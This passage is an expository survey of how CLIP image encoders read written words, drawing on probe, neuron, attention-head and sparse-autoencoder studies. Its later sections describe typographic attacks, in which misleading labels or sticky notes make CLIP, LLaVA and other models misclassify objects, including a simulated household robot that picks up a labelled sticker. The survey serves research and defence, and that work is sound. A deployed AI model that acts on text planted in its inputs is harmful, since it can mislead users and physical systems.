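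To study sentiment more closely, Vennam and colleagues rendered sentences from SST-2 and a second set of film reviews in twelve fonts, trained a separate linear probe on each font, and tested each probe on all twelve. They used two models, one trained on LAION-5B and one they call OpenClip, which appears to be OpenAI's. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of relevant cases a classifier finds with the share of its findings that are right, and chance is about 0.5.

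In tests of OpenClip on SST-2, a probe trained on sentences in Roboto, a plain modern font, scored 0.77 on new sentences in Roboto, 0.76 in Times New Roman and 0.77 in Cedarville, which imitates handwriting. It scored 0.64 in Grey Qo, an ornate script, but a probe trained on Grey Qo reached only 0.65, so the main problem there seems to be legibility. Probes that relied on particular letter shapes shouldn't have worked across such different fonts, so these results are good evidence that much of what the encoder encodes about the words doesn't depend on the font.

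The study also used two kinds of garbled text as controls. One was a cipher that shifts every letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, so a shift of nine turns "good" into "pxxm". The other shuffled all the characters in a sentence, including the spaces. Probes trained on garbled text scored between 0.53 and 0.63 when tested on garbled text, and no better than chance on normal text.

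| | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher | Sentence length, word lengths, repeated words and letter patterns | Familiar words and their meaning |
| Shuffled characters | The characters themselves and their number | Words, word order and meaning |

The controls rule out some simple explanations, for example that negative reviews are longer or use certain letters more often. Vennam and colleagues go further and conclude that CLIP encodes the text by meaning and not by character associations. They reason that the cipher always turns "good" into "pxxm", so a probe that relied on keywords should also be able to learn the ciphered ones.

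That holds only if the encoder represents "pxxm" as distinctly as "good", which is doubtful. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of captions written in ordinary words, so training did little to teach it ciphered ones. It can match nonsense strings, but picking out one such word in a full sentence of nonsense is much harder. The cipher therefore removes the encoder's familiarity with the words as well as their meaning. Neither control rules out a probe that simply detects "dull" and "brilliant". Shuffling the order of whole words, or comparing "good" with "not good", could test for this.

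Vennam and colleagues also compared CLIP with Llama 3, a language model. They rendered 1,000 photo captions as images and measured whether captions close together in CLIP are also close together in Llama 3. Their measure, linear CKA, runs from 0 to 1. For the OpenClip model, the image encoder scored between 0.13 and 0.27 depending on the font, and the text encoder scored 0.23. When the text was garbled, the image encoder scored 0.04 to 0.07.

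The image encoder's sentence representations therefore resemble Llama 3's about as much as the text encoder's do, though a score of 0.23 is low. Four fonts also exceeded the text encoder's score, which was supposed to be the upper limit, so small differences on this measure probably mean little. The agreement between CLIP's own two encoders is more informative. In the LAION-trained model, it was 0.72 for captions in Roboto and still 0.38 when the characters were shuffled, so some of it evidently comes from letters alone.

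*MIEB* (2025), a benchmark for image encoders, tests sentences without training a probe. It renders pairs of English sentences as images and compares the similarity of their embeddings with people's ratings of how similar the sentences are. The best possible score is 100. OpenAI's models scored between 54.4 and 66.1, and a large LAION-trained model scored 70.9. Of two OpenAI models that differ mainly in patch size, the one with smaller patches scored almost 12 points higher, though the smallest patches don't guarantee a good result. As with the reviews, a model can get much of its score by detecting which words the two sentences share.

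Hateful Memes looks like the most demanding of OpenAI's tests, because the picture and the text often have to be understood together. CLIP's linear probe came within 0.7 points of the best system, which received the text as a transcript. Kirk and colleagues give reasons for caution. A classifier that used only the words in the memes, ignoring their order, was right 60.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The winning entry in the dataset's competition exploited a statistical regularity created by how Facebook built the dataset. CLIP's features did beat a text-only model given the correct wording, with an F1 score of 0.556 against 0.408, but they also capture the rest of the picture. The benchmark can't show how much of CLIP's success comes from reading.

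### Word order

Some evidence suggests that CLIP registers more than a list of words. Karki and colleagues rendered short phrases such as "3 apples", "tiny orange" and "apple right of banana" as images, and tested whether MetaCLIP's image encoder could match them with pictures of fruit. The encoder ranked the right match first at a rate well above chance, but still low. It did best on numbers, less well on sizes, and worst on directions.

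Only the directions depend on word order, since "banana right of apple" and "apple right of banana" contain the same words. CLIP could fail on the directions even if it read the text correctly, because it is known to be poor at judging left and right in pictures, and web captions rarely specify which object is on which side.

In another test, Karki and colleagues rendered five words at a time, circled one that can belong to more than one part of speech, and trained a probe to identify its part of speech. The results resembled those for single words. The task requires the encoder to combine the circled word with its neighbours, but registering that "the" is nearby might be enough. A more direct test would render "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" and compare each image with both sentences as text, although a poor result could still come from the text encoder.

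CLIP's training gives little reward for attending to word order, and probably little for reading non-Latin scripts. The tests described here use English words, Latin letters or digits. OpenAI started its list of search queries with the words that occur at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so captions in Arabic or Chinese were probably rare in the training data. An encoder that gets 90% on English words could be close to guessing on Arabic signs.

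## Where written words are represented in the image encoder

A photograph of a spider looks almost nothing like a picture of the word "spider", but CLIP can give both a high score with a caption about spiders. The image encoder could do this with one feature that either picture activates, or with separate features for the animal and the word that raise the scores of the same captions.

The contrastive loss does little to separate a photo of a spider from an image of the word "spider" in the final embedding, since captions that both contain "spider" give the two images similar targets. Suppose the encoder added a component meaning "this spider is only written", at right angles to every caption embedding. The component would not change the image embedding's dot product with any caption, but it would lengthen the image embedding, and cosine similarity divides by that length. A component half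 as long as the rest of the embedding would shrink every CLIP score by about 11%. The gap between the scores of the right caption and the wrong ones would shrink in proportion, which usually raises the loss.

Training on web captions rewards the encoder for distinguishing a written word from the object it names when captions mention a poster or a logo, and for recognizing spelling when two captions differ only in a name. The final embedding could therefore keep some information about what is written. The loss does not constrain how earlier layers process letters and animals, as long as the final embedding is good.

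### Neurons that respond to both

The earliest evidence comes from single neurons, each of which is one of the numbers that a layer computes. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers examined a CLIP model whose image encoder is an enlarged ResNet-50. They searched a dataset for the images that activated each neuron most. They also used feature visualization, in which a program gradually adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron more active. They later tested how neurons responded to images of dictionary words.

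Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the best-known CLIP neuron by looking at the images that activated it. It responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI compares it with a neuron in the human brain that responded to photographs and sketches of the actress Halle Berry and to her written name, but not to other names. Another CLIP neuron responds to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". OpenAI used this neuron to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, so the neuron's response to text apparently influences CLIP's output.

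These neurons show that pictures and words activate some of the same units in the highest layers, but the encoder may still represent the difference between them. If the spider neuron is equally active for the animal and the word, a second neuron that responds only to lettering could distinguish the two. The images that activate a neuron most are also an extreme sample. Nick Cammarata, who labelled more than 1,500 images for the study, found that some neurons behave differently at medium and strong activation.

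Failing to find a neuron for something is weak evidence that CLIP doesn't represent it. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron. OpenAI suspects that the information lies in a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, or in something more complex. Many written words could be represented the same way.

### Splitting the embedding

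*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* examined the whole embedding. The researchers first had CLIP classify photographs by comparing them with pictures of the written category names, without using the text encoder. A photograph of a playground, for example, should be closest to a picture of the word "playground". CLIP classified 10.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, against 0.1% by chance. When it compared the photographs with the category names as text instead, it classified 56.7% correctly. The embeddings of photographs and pictures of the matching words are therefore related, but far from interchangeable.

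CLIP's ability to match nonsense strings, which name nothing, shows that the embedding also contains information about letters.

The researchers then tried to separate this information from the rest. They trained a matrix, W, that projects each embedding of 512 numbers to a vector with fewer numbers, keeping some directions of the space and discarding others. They applied W to both image and caption embeddings, and used a penalty to keep its directions at right angles and of equal length.

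The training data consisted of ImageNet photographs with their labels, pictures of random strings with the same strings as text, and copies of the photographs with the strings written on them. Half of the strings were real words and half nonsense. The "learn to spell" projection learned to match written strings with their text and to stop matching photographs with their labels. The "forget to spell" projection learned to match photographs with their labels, whether or not the photographs had text on them, and to ignore the text.

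The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The reading tests had about 20,000 candidates.

| Task | Full embedding, 512 numbers | "Learn to spell", 64 numbers | "Forget to spell", 256 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify ImageNet photographs | 56.7 | 0.2 | 50.4 |
| Classify the photographs with a string written on them | 33.0 | 0.1 | 40.6 |
| Match pictures of real words with the words | 76.3 | 91.9 | 1.4 |
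| Match pictures of nonsense strings with the strings | 61.9 | 88.2 | 0.1 |

Text can be read more accurately from an eighth of the original dimensions than from the full embedding, but those dimensions are almost useless for recognising objects. This is partly because the training penalised object recognition. But even without that penalty, a version trained only to match pictures of strings with their text classified just 1.0% of the photographs correctly. A version trained only to match photographs with their labels could read 2.1% of real words and 0.08% of nonsense strings. The directions useful for reading evidently contribute little to recognising objects, and vice versa.

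The separation is incomplete, though. The projection that removes spelling lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 6.3 points. With it, writing a string on a photograph still lowered accuracy by 9.8 points, compared with 23.7 points for the full embedding. The researchers also photographed 20 objects with misleading handwritten labels. The projection raised CLIP's accuracy on these from 49.4% to 77.2%, which left almost a quarter of the answers wrong. Some of these errors may have occurred because CLIP failed to recognise the object, not because of the label.

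Some overlap would also explain why CLIP reads real words slightly better than nonsense under the "forget to spell" projection. If a little of a word's meaning lies in the directions that CLIP uses for objects, a projection that preserves object recognition can't remove it. The results still rule out complete overlap between the representations of words and objects at the output. They can't show where in the encoder the word information comes from, because the projections act only on the final embedding.

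### When words reach the summary token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced written words through the layers of five CLIP models whose image encoders are Vision Transformers. These encoders represent each image patch as a vector, called a token, and add one token that belongs to no patch. This class token, or summary token, collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the image embedding.

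Each layer has two parts. In the attention part, several attention heads copy information between tokens, and each head selects its source tokens differently. In the other part, a small network called an MLP processes each token separately.

Hufe and colleagues took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each. A photograph of a dog, for example, might have "banana" written on it. For every layer, they trained two linear probes on the summary token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the word. Since the two labels always differed, a probe couldn't identify the word by recognising the object.

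Accuracy for objects rose gradually from layer to layer. For words, it was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the end in all five models. The summary token therefore contains the word in an easily accessible form even when the picture shows something else.

The 99% accuracy is less impressive as a measure of reading because the probe only had to distinguish 100 known words in three common fonts. The encoder could also have processed the letters in the early layers, where accuracy was low, because the probes tested only the summary token. The patch tokens could already have contained the word before any head copied it to the summary token.

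Probe accuracy for both objects and words tended to rise after a layer's attention part and fall after its MLP, which indicates that attention brings the information in. Hufe and colleagues also counted the independent directions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the summary token. In the middle layers of the smallest model, this number rose and fell in the same way. They therefore looked for the source of the word information among the attention heads.

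### The heads that look at lettering

To find these heads, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little. They measured how much of the attention that the summary token pays to patches goes to the patches with text:

text share of a head = attention to patches with text / attention to all patches

In the smallest model, ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for the text, but a few scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. These heads were all in the second half of the network, and the word probe's accuracy began to rise steeply only after their layers.

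A high score on this test alone is weak evidence. The text was always in the same place, so a head that always attends to the bottom of a picture would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues therefore examined the top-scoring head in ViT-B on the ImageNet photographs, where the text could be anywhere. It attended more to patches when a photograph had added text. It also responded strongly to a separate group of the original photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices.

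When there is no text, this head directs more of its attention to the summary token, which may leave the head effectively inactive. Hufe and colleagues set the share of attention that such heads gave to the summary token, and the higher they set it, the less often a written word misled the model. They changed only the attention of the chosen heads, so this is better evidence than a correlation between attention and accuracy.

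### Switching the heads off

For each model, Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by text share and switched them off one at a time. To switch a head off, they set its contribution to the summary token to zero and left the patch tokens unchanged. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on photographs with a wrong word. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement.

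Arrows in the table show accuracy before and after, in per cent. The fourth column gives the unaltered model's accuracy when a text detector finds the lettering and a program blurs it. The last column gives results from a zero-shot test on photographed words from IIIT5K, using a short list of candidates.

| Model | Heads switched off | Photographs with a wrong word | Lettering blurred instead | Ordinary photographs | Reading words |
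|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 68.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 80.0 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 80.8 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

Switching off 4.5% to 10.1% of the attention heads gave two thirds to nine tenths of the improvement from blurring the text. The heads were chosen for their effect on printed words added by software, but the models also improved by 9 to 31 points on three collections of photographs with handwritten notes. On ordinary photographs of food and aircraft, the largest loss was 1.7 points, so these heads matter very little for recognising objects.

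The heads that Hufe and colleagues turned off can't be the only route for words, because the three largest models could still read more than half of the words in the IIIT5K test without them. Some of the information may reach the summary token through heads that were left on, perhaps because those heads also help with objects. Information about the words also remains in the patch tokens, and Hufe and colleagues warn that systems such as LLaVA, which pass patch tokens to a language model, may still be open to attack.

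Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found heads with similar effects by a different method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They drew random directions in each head's output and calculated how much patches with text contributed to each direction. They then redirected the attention of the most text-focused heads to the summary token. In ViT-H, doing this to four heads reduced the share of photographs that the model labelled with the misleading word from 42.0% to 27.1%, and doing it to 15 heads reduced the share to 15.4%. Accuracy at identifying the objects rose from 53.4% to 66.5% with four heads and to 76.3% with 15.

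This method considers only the last fifth of the layers, while ViT-B's top-scoring head in the *Dyslexify* experiments is near the middle of the network. Yet the two methods raise ViT-B's accuracy on one of the handwritten collections to almost the same level, 68.7% and 68.3%. The two sets of heads may overlap. Later heads may also depend on what earlier heads have written to the summary token, in which case blocking the word at either stage would work.

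### Looking for word features and object features

A head can contain many features, so evidence about heads doesn't show whether a feature such as "spider" responds to the word, the animal or both. To look for individual features, researchers have used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a large dictionary of directions and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. They hope each direction will represent one recognisable thing, which single neurons often don't.

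In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries of 49,152 features for CLIP's ViT-B/32. They selected last-layer features that were more active on average when photographs had a wrong word written on them, along with features that had similar directions. Setting these 495 features to zero raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on the labelled objects from the projection study. Accuracy rose by only 4 and 6 points on two other collections, and fell by 0.7 points on ImageNet.

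About 1% of the features therefore account for much of the effect of written words, but the selection favours features that respond to text in general. There were 100 possible words, so a feature that responded to only one of them would be active on about one photograph in a hundred. Its activation would have to rise by about 100 on those photographs to meet the threshold, an average increase of 1. The method would probably miss a feature that responded to both spiders and the word "spider" for the same reason.

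Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, measured what features do to the output. They trained dictionaries of 30,000 features on the final summary token of several CLIP models and estimated how much the CLIP score would change without each feature:

effect of a feature = score with the feature − score with the feature set to zero

A feature can be very active yet barely affect a particular caption's score, and a list of its most activating images wouldn't show this. Dreyer and colleagues found hundreds of features that contributed to scores in unexpected ways, and traced them to visual typography, words with several meanings, compound nouns and peculiarities of the dataset. Features for lettering therefore still exist in the last layer, and CLIP uses some of them to score captions.

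Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, trained a separate dictionary for each attention head in the last fifth of the layers. They describe object features, which respond to images that look alike, such as pictures of Siamese cats or mallards, and word features, which respond to images that share only similar lettering. One word feature responds to both images with "Tamron" and images with "Tabor", which fits the other evidence that CLIP often places similar spellings close together.

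According to the paper, individual heads contain overwhelmingly one kind of feature or the other. A pattern in the late layers supports this, where heads whose features respond to images unlike each other tend to be the ones that depend on patches with text. Averaged over five models, suppressing the heads that depend most on text raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text from 57.7% to 76.7% and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.4 points.

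These measures are poorly suited to finding features that combine words and objects. A feature that responded to both spiders and the word "spider" would probably get a middling score on each measure, and the method leaves heads with middling scores unassigned. The most direct test would measure each feature's response to images of a spider without text and images of the word without a spider. Neither the single-head dictionaries nor the 495 features came from such a test, so OpenAI's neurons are still the clearest examples of features that respond to both.

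### How separate routes lead to the same caption

The findings about neurons and heads are compatible, because a Vision Transformer can process words and objects separately and still combine the results at the end. Each head adds its output to the summary token, so the token's final state is a sum of contributions from many heads and MLPs. One head can add a vector because it has detected the shape of a spider, and another can add a similar vector because it has detected the word "spider". A neuron that takes this sum as input would respond to both the shape and the word.

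The two contributions don't have to be similar, because a caption embedding can have several parts. Suppose the text encoder represents the caption "spider" as the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length, one for the animal and one for the spelling. If the embedding of a spider photograph points along the animal vector and the embedding of a picture of the word points along the spelling vector, each embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the caption and 0 with the other image. Both help to identify the caption, so the loss rewards both.

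CLIP seems to be somewhere between this extreme and a complete merger. Pictures of words match photographs of the objects they name far more often than chance, so the two kinds of image must share some directions. But CLIP matches photographs to category names much better when the names are given as text rather than as pictures of words, and the "forget to spell" projection removes most of CLIP's ability to read while keeping most of its ability to recognize objects. This is what one would expect if much of the match between a written word and its caption depends on spelling.

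The evidence comes from different kinds of encoder, which limits how closely the results can be compared. OpenAI found its neurons in a ResNet, while the work on attention heads used Vision Transformers trained on LAION-2B. Switching off a few dozen heads in the Vision Transformers removes much of the influence of written words but barely changes the recognition of ordinary photographs, so these models handle the two at least partly separately.

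## Why a written word can outweigh the object

Although CLIP processes words and objects partly separately, a written name often changes its answer about the object. Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but fails when the usual link between cue and answer breaks. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them will fail on a cow on a beach.

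Text in web images predicts captions well. Maini and colleagues sorted 500 LAION images by hand and found that 248 contained text, which fitted the caption in 199 cases (80%). The label on the apple doesn't fit the object, and CLIP gets the fruit wrong. CLIP is trained to find an image's caption, so reading the word on a package is a sound method when the caption repeats that word. Reading the word meets the definition of a shortcut only when someone uses the same score to name the object in a photograph.

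### How a label can change the answer

Text in web images probably seldom contradicts what they show. For example, a shop has no reason to label an apple with the name of a music player. The unrelated text in the other 49 sampled images included items such as website names, which don't refer to a different object. Training therefore included few false labels and did little to make CLIP give them less weight than the rest of the picture.

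A word also varies less in appearance than the object it names. A dog can be any of hundreds of breeds, seen from any angle or partly hidden, while the word "dog" is always the same three letters. This should make the word easier to detect reliably, but it can't be the whole explanation. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* compared CLIP's embeddings of colour words in coloured ink with its embeddings of plain colours and of grey words. Adding different words to the colours moved the embeddings further apart than adding different colours to the words, even though a colour is visually simpler than any word. This may be because captions often repeat the text in an image but rarely mention the colour of its ink.

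When a photographed object has a false written label, CLIP's embedding still contains information about the object. Near the encoder's output, the probes that Hufe and colleagues trained could identify both the object and the word. Zero-shot classification, however, gives each caption a single score. A high score for "a photo of an iPod" can come from the look of a music player or from the word "iPod" on a piece of paper, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. When the word and the object don't match, they raise the scores of different captions, and CLIP chooses the caption with the higher score.

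A small contribution can be enough. A trained CLIP usually has a temperature of 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the scores by 100. If two captions differ by 0.03 in their scores, the odds between them are

exp(100 × 0.03) = e³ ≈ 20 to 1

Suppose a photo of an unlabelled apple scores 0.28 with "a photo of an apple" and 0.20 with "a photo of an iPod". These numbers are invented, and for simplicity we assume that adding a label to the apple changes only the second score.

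| Picture | Score for "apple" | Score for "iPod" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple without a label | 0.28 | 0.20 | 3,000 to 1 for "apple" |
| Label adds 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 20 to 1 for "apple" |
| Label adds 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | Even |
| Label adds 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 20 to 1 for "iPod" |

Scores of this size are realistic. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) measured CLIP scores for items in simulated homes. The item that matched the caption scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other items scored between 0.17 and 0.25, so the gap could be as small as 0.03. In LAION images that contain text, painting over the words that also appeared in the caption lowered the score by slightly more than 0.03 on average.

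The factor of 100 affects only how confident the answer looks. A lead of 0.001 would also make "iPod" the top answer, with a probability of about 52% in a choice between two. Even when the probability for "iPod" is 95%, CLIP may still have detected the apple. In the last row of the table, the score for "apple" is as high as it was without the label.

### How often OpenAI's attacks worked

The labelled apple is a single demonstration. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measures how often such attacks succeed, using a program that put the same text in the same eight places on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. A linear probe on the features of an enlarged ResNet-50 version of CLIP classified the photographs, and it was right 74.2% of the time without added text. An attack succeeded if it changed the probe's top answer to the target category.

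| Text added | Target category | Share of pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| "$$$" | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks worked 97% of the time. In OpenAI's best-known example apart from the apple, dollar signs made CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank, but they worked on only about a third of the photographs. These rates aren't typical of arbitrary words, because the researchers looked for text that would work well. They found some by checking which words activated particular neurons, and some by trying short ImageNet category names.

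Three of the four texts in the table are neither the name of the target category nor part of it. "Meow" can make CLIP's features resemble those it produces for a Siamese cat because CLIP has learned which words and things go together. Recognising that a word is not the object's name would therefore not be enough to prevent the error.

For a photograph of a meerkat with "iPod" written on it eight times, the classifier gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Adding "pizza" to a picture of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7%. Before the word was added, the correct breed had a probability of only 17.5%. Such a picture should be easier to misclassify than one for which a single label has a high probability.

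### Training without images that contain text

Cao and colleagues tested whether the shortcut depends on the training data. They built a test set called ImageNet-Atr by writing a wrong category name at a random position on each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs. To choose names that would be easy to confuse with the right ones, they ran OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on 1% of the photographs and, for each category, picked the one the model most often mistook it for. If a category had no mistakes in the sample, they used the category whose name had the most similar text embedding.

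One per cent is only 500 photographs, and the model classifies about two thirds of ImageNet correctly, so it can't have made many more than 150 mistakes. That is too few to cover 1,000 categories, so most of the wrong names must have come from the text embeddings.

All the models in the table use a ViT-B/16 image encoder. Cao and colleagues compared the losses of the last four on batches with and without text.

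| Model | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-Atr accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 68.35% | 31.65% | 36.7 |
| Trained on LAION data | 66.99% | 29.35% | 37.6 |
| Apple, all 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.9 |
| Apple, random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.18% | 35.72% | 32.5 |
| Apple, 1.1 billion pairs with text blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 22.6 |
| Apple, 0.7 billion pairs without text in the images | 70.77% | 68.78% | 2.0 |

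The two accuracies for OpenAI's model add up to exactly 100, which could be a coincidence or a copying error. Either way, the best comparison is between the two models that Apple trained on 0.7 billion pairs, since Cao and colleagues gave them the same design and the same number of training steps. A wrong word lowered accuracy by 32.5 points for the model trained on random pairs, but by only 2.0 points for the model trained without images of text. Some of that smaller drop may have occurred because the word covered part of the picture.

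This is strong evidence that the shortcut comes from the data. Both models reduce an image to one vector and compare it with each caption by a single score, so this design doesn't produce the shortcut unless the model has also learned to respond to words. The experiment can't show whether that learning requires captions that transcribe the text, because the filter removed every image with detected text, whatever its caption. The filter also changed the mix of pictures by removing posters and book covers.

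Blurring was much less effective than removing the images, although it was meant to make the lettering illegible. Cao and colleagues don't test why, but the text detector may be part of the reason. If the detector finds the title on a poster but misses the small print, filtering removes the whole poster, while blurring leaves the small print readable. Blurring also preserves a word's position and rough length, and the caption may still contain the word, so training still rewards using these clues.

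Apple's filtered model may have lost most of its ability to read. If it read category names as well as the other models do, its small drop on ImageNet-Atr would be hard to explain, though it might read them and give them little weight. Cao and colleagues accept that it may be unable to understand text and would overlook a title on a book cover. They argue that a separate OCR program should handle reading, but they did not measure how much of this ability the model had lost. It improved on ordinary photographs, classifying more of ImageNet correctly and matching COCO photographs with captions slightly better, but neither task depends much on reading.

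### Photographs with handwritten notes

A program pasted the text in ImageNet-Atr onto photographs, while *SCAM* tested real notes in real scenes. Nine people wrote words on sticky notes, placed each note next to an unrelated object and took photographs with their phones. The 1,162 images include 660 different objects and 206 different words or phrases.

The researchers made two edited copies of each photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's colour, which removed the word but left the rest of the scene unchanged. In the other, they printed the word on the note in a standard font. They then gave each model two labels, the object's name and the word on the note, such as "clock" and "taxi" for a clock with a note that reads "taxi". Each label's embedding was an average over many templates, such as "a photo of a clock" and "a painting of a clock".

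Across 99 CLIP-style models, handwritten notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and printed notes lowered it by 36. Among models that did well on the photographs without notes, about 95% of the handwritten notes that fooled a model also fooled it when printed. This supports using pasted text in tests such as ImageNet-Atr, although pasted text may exaggerate the problem.

The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model with 336-by-336-pixel input fell from 99.2% to 33.9% when the photographs included notes with the wrong label. Guessing between the two labels would give 50%, but the model chose the written word about twice as often as the object. Larger notes reduced accuracy more. This may be because more legible text adds more to the score, but photographs with larger notes may also show less of the object.

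The choice of training data made a large difference here too. The next table compares ViT-B/16 models trained on differently selected pairs from DataComp's pool, with the same number of training samples.

| How the pairs were chosen | Accuracy without writing | Accuracy with a handwritten note |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet categories | 98.4% | 91.8% |
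| Images that resemble ImageNet photographs | 98.5% | 91.0% |
| High CLIP scores | 98.5% | 71.2% |

The OpenAI model that supplied the CLIP scores for the last row was itself easily fooled, with an accuracy of 40.1% on photographs with notes. Filtering with its scores made the new model 17.6 points more vulnerable. This fits the finding that such filters favour images whose words appear in the caption. The new model is unlikely to be worse at recognising objects in general, because filtering by CLIP score usually improves object recognition.

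However, models rank differently on photographs with handwritten notes than on ImageNet-Atr. On the photographs, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 scored 39.7%, while a ViT-B/16 trained on LAION-2B scored 69.2%. On ImageNet-Atr, the LAION-trained model did slightly worse than OpenAI's. The two tests differ in many ways, including the number of labels and how closely the wrong word resembles the right one, and the ImageNet-Atr figure for OpenAI's model may be a misprint.

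*SCAM* also tested chat models, which answer questions about images in words. The LLaVA models use the same OpenAI image encoder that scored 33.9% by itself. LLaVA-34B, which combines this encoder with a large language model, chose the right object in 84.9% of the photographs with notes. The encoder's output must therefore contain much information about the object that the single CLIP score doesn't use. LLaVA scored only between 39.5% and 58.4% with smaller language models, so the information is not always easy to use.

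GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.2. Both are older models, so their results may not apply to current ones. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the question did not make the chat models noticeably more reliable.

### A robot that picks up the label

The errors can have physical consequences if a robot uses CLIP to recognise objects. Iranmanesh and Liu studied a simulated household robot that had to find an object, pick it up and carry it to another place. The robot's usual object detector is not vulnerable to written words, so they added CLIP and used it for the final decision. CLIP scored how well each item the detector found matched the name of the object the robot was looking for. The robot treated the highest-scoring item as its target if the score was above 0.28.

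The researchers put a sticker with the target's name on a surface closer to the robot's starting point than the target was. Of 1,199 tasks, they used the 59 that the robot had completed without a sticker or had failed only at the last step, putting the object down. With the sticker present, the robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of them. In 37 cases it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker.

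The robot stored CLIP's answer in a map of the home and didn't check it again before picking something up. In several tasks it explored elsewhere for a few seconds and then returned to the sticker. In seven tasks it delivered the wrong item to the requested place.

A higher threshold wouldn't have helped, because any threshold that excluded the stickers would have excluded the real objects too. According to Iranmanesh and Liu, both scored between 0.28 and 0.30. A cup and a sticker with the word "cup" on it both fit the caption, and the robot had only the score to tell them apart. The researchers suggest checking the object again just before the robot picks it up and not relying on CLIP's answer when an OCR program finds text, but they didn't test these changes.

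The 68% failure rate is not a reliable estimate for real household robots, because the researchers added the vulnerable classifier themselves and, although they describe the viewing conditions as uncontrolled, placed the stickers where the robot would see them easily. The experiment still shows how one wrong label can affect everything a robot does afterwards.

### Whether "iPod" is a wrong answer

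A possible defence of CLIP is that "iPod" is a reasonable caption for an apple with "iPod" written on it. Someone who posted the photograph online might well mention the label. If the only choices are "apple" and "iPod", neither describes the whole picture, and the model cannot answer "an apple with a note that reads iPod". The test then measures which part of the picture influences the model more, and whether either answer is wrong depends on what the user wanted to know.

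A fairer test would include captions for the whole scene. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) paired such captions with 500 ImageNet photographs that had a wrong category name printed on them. One caption described the right object with the wrong word written on top, and another described the wrong object with the same word on top. Both mention the word, so choosing correctly between them depends on recognising the object. *SCAM* reports that this line of work attributes chat models' errors to how they combine images and language, rather than to faults in their image encoders. LLaVA-34B's results partly support this, since the model used the output of an easily fooled encoder fairly well.

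Giving CLIP more specific captions doesn't always help, though. The Stroop experiments in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* used ten colour words in ten ink colours. CLIP had to choose among ten captions such as "The text says red", and separately among ten that said what colour the text was written in. Only the second set is about ink colour, so for the word "red" in blue ink, the one correct caption in that set is the one that names blue.

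When a colour word appeared in ink of a different colour, CLIP identified the word 97.8% of the time and the ink colour only about 20% of the time. SigLIP-2, a newer model of the same type, identified every word but identified the ink colour only 5–6% of the time, less than the 10% expected from guessing. With the letters scrambled, CLIP identified the ink colour about 78% of the time, so it can recognise the colour when no colour word interferes.

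A vague question doesn't explain these errors, but the image encoder may not be the only cause. CLIP's text encoder may represent the captions for "says blue" and "written in blue" too similarly, since both contain the word "blue". In that case, even an image embedding that perfectly separated the word from its ink color would be of little use for choosing between them.

The attacks OpenAI measured on 1,000 photographs are further evidence against the defence, because they used a linear probe and no captions. The probe had learned its categories from labelled photographs, where "waste container" refers to an object, but writing "trash" on other photographs still made it choose that category. Its training photographs probably included few examples of misleading text, so training did little to make the probe ignore the parts of CLIP's features that respond to words.

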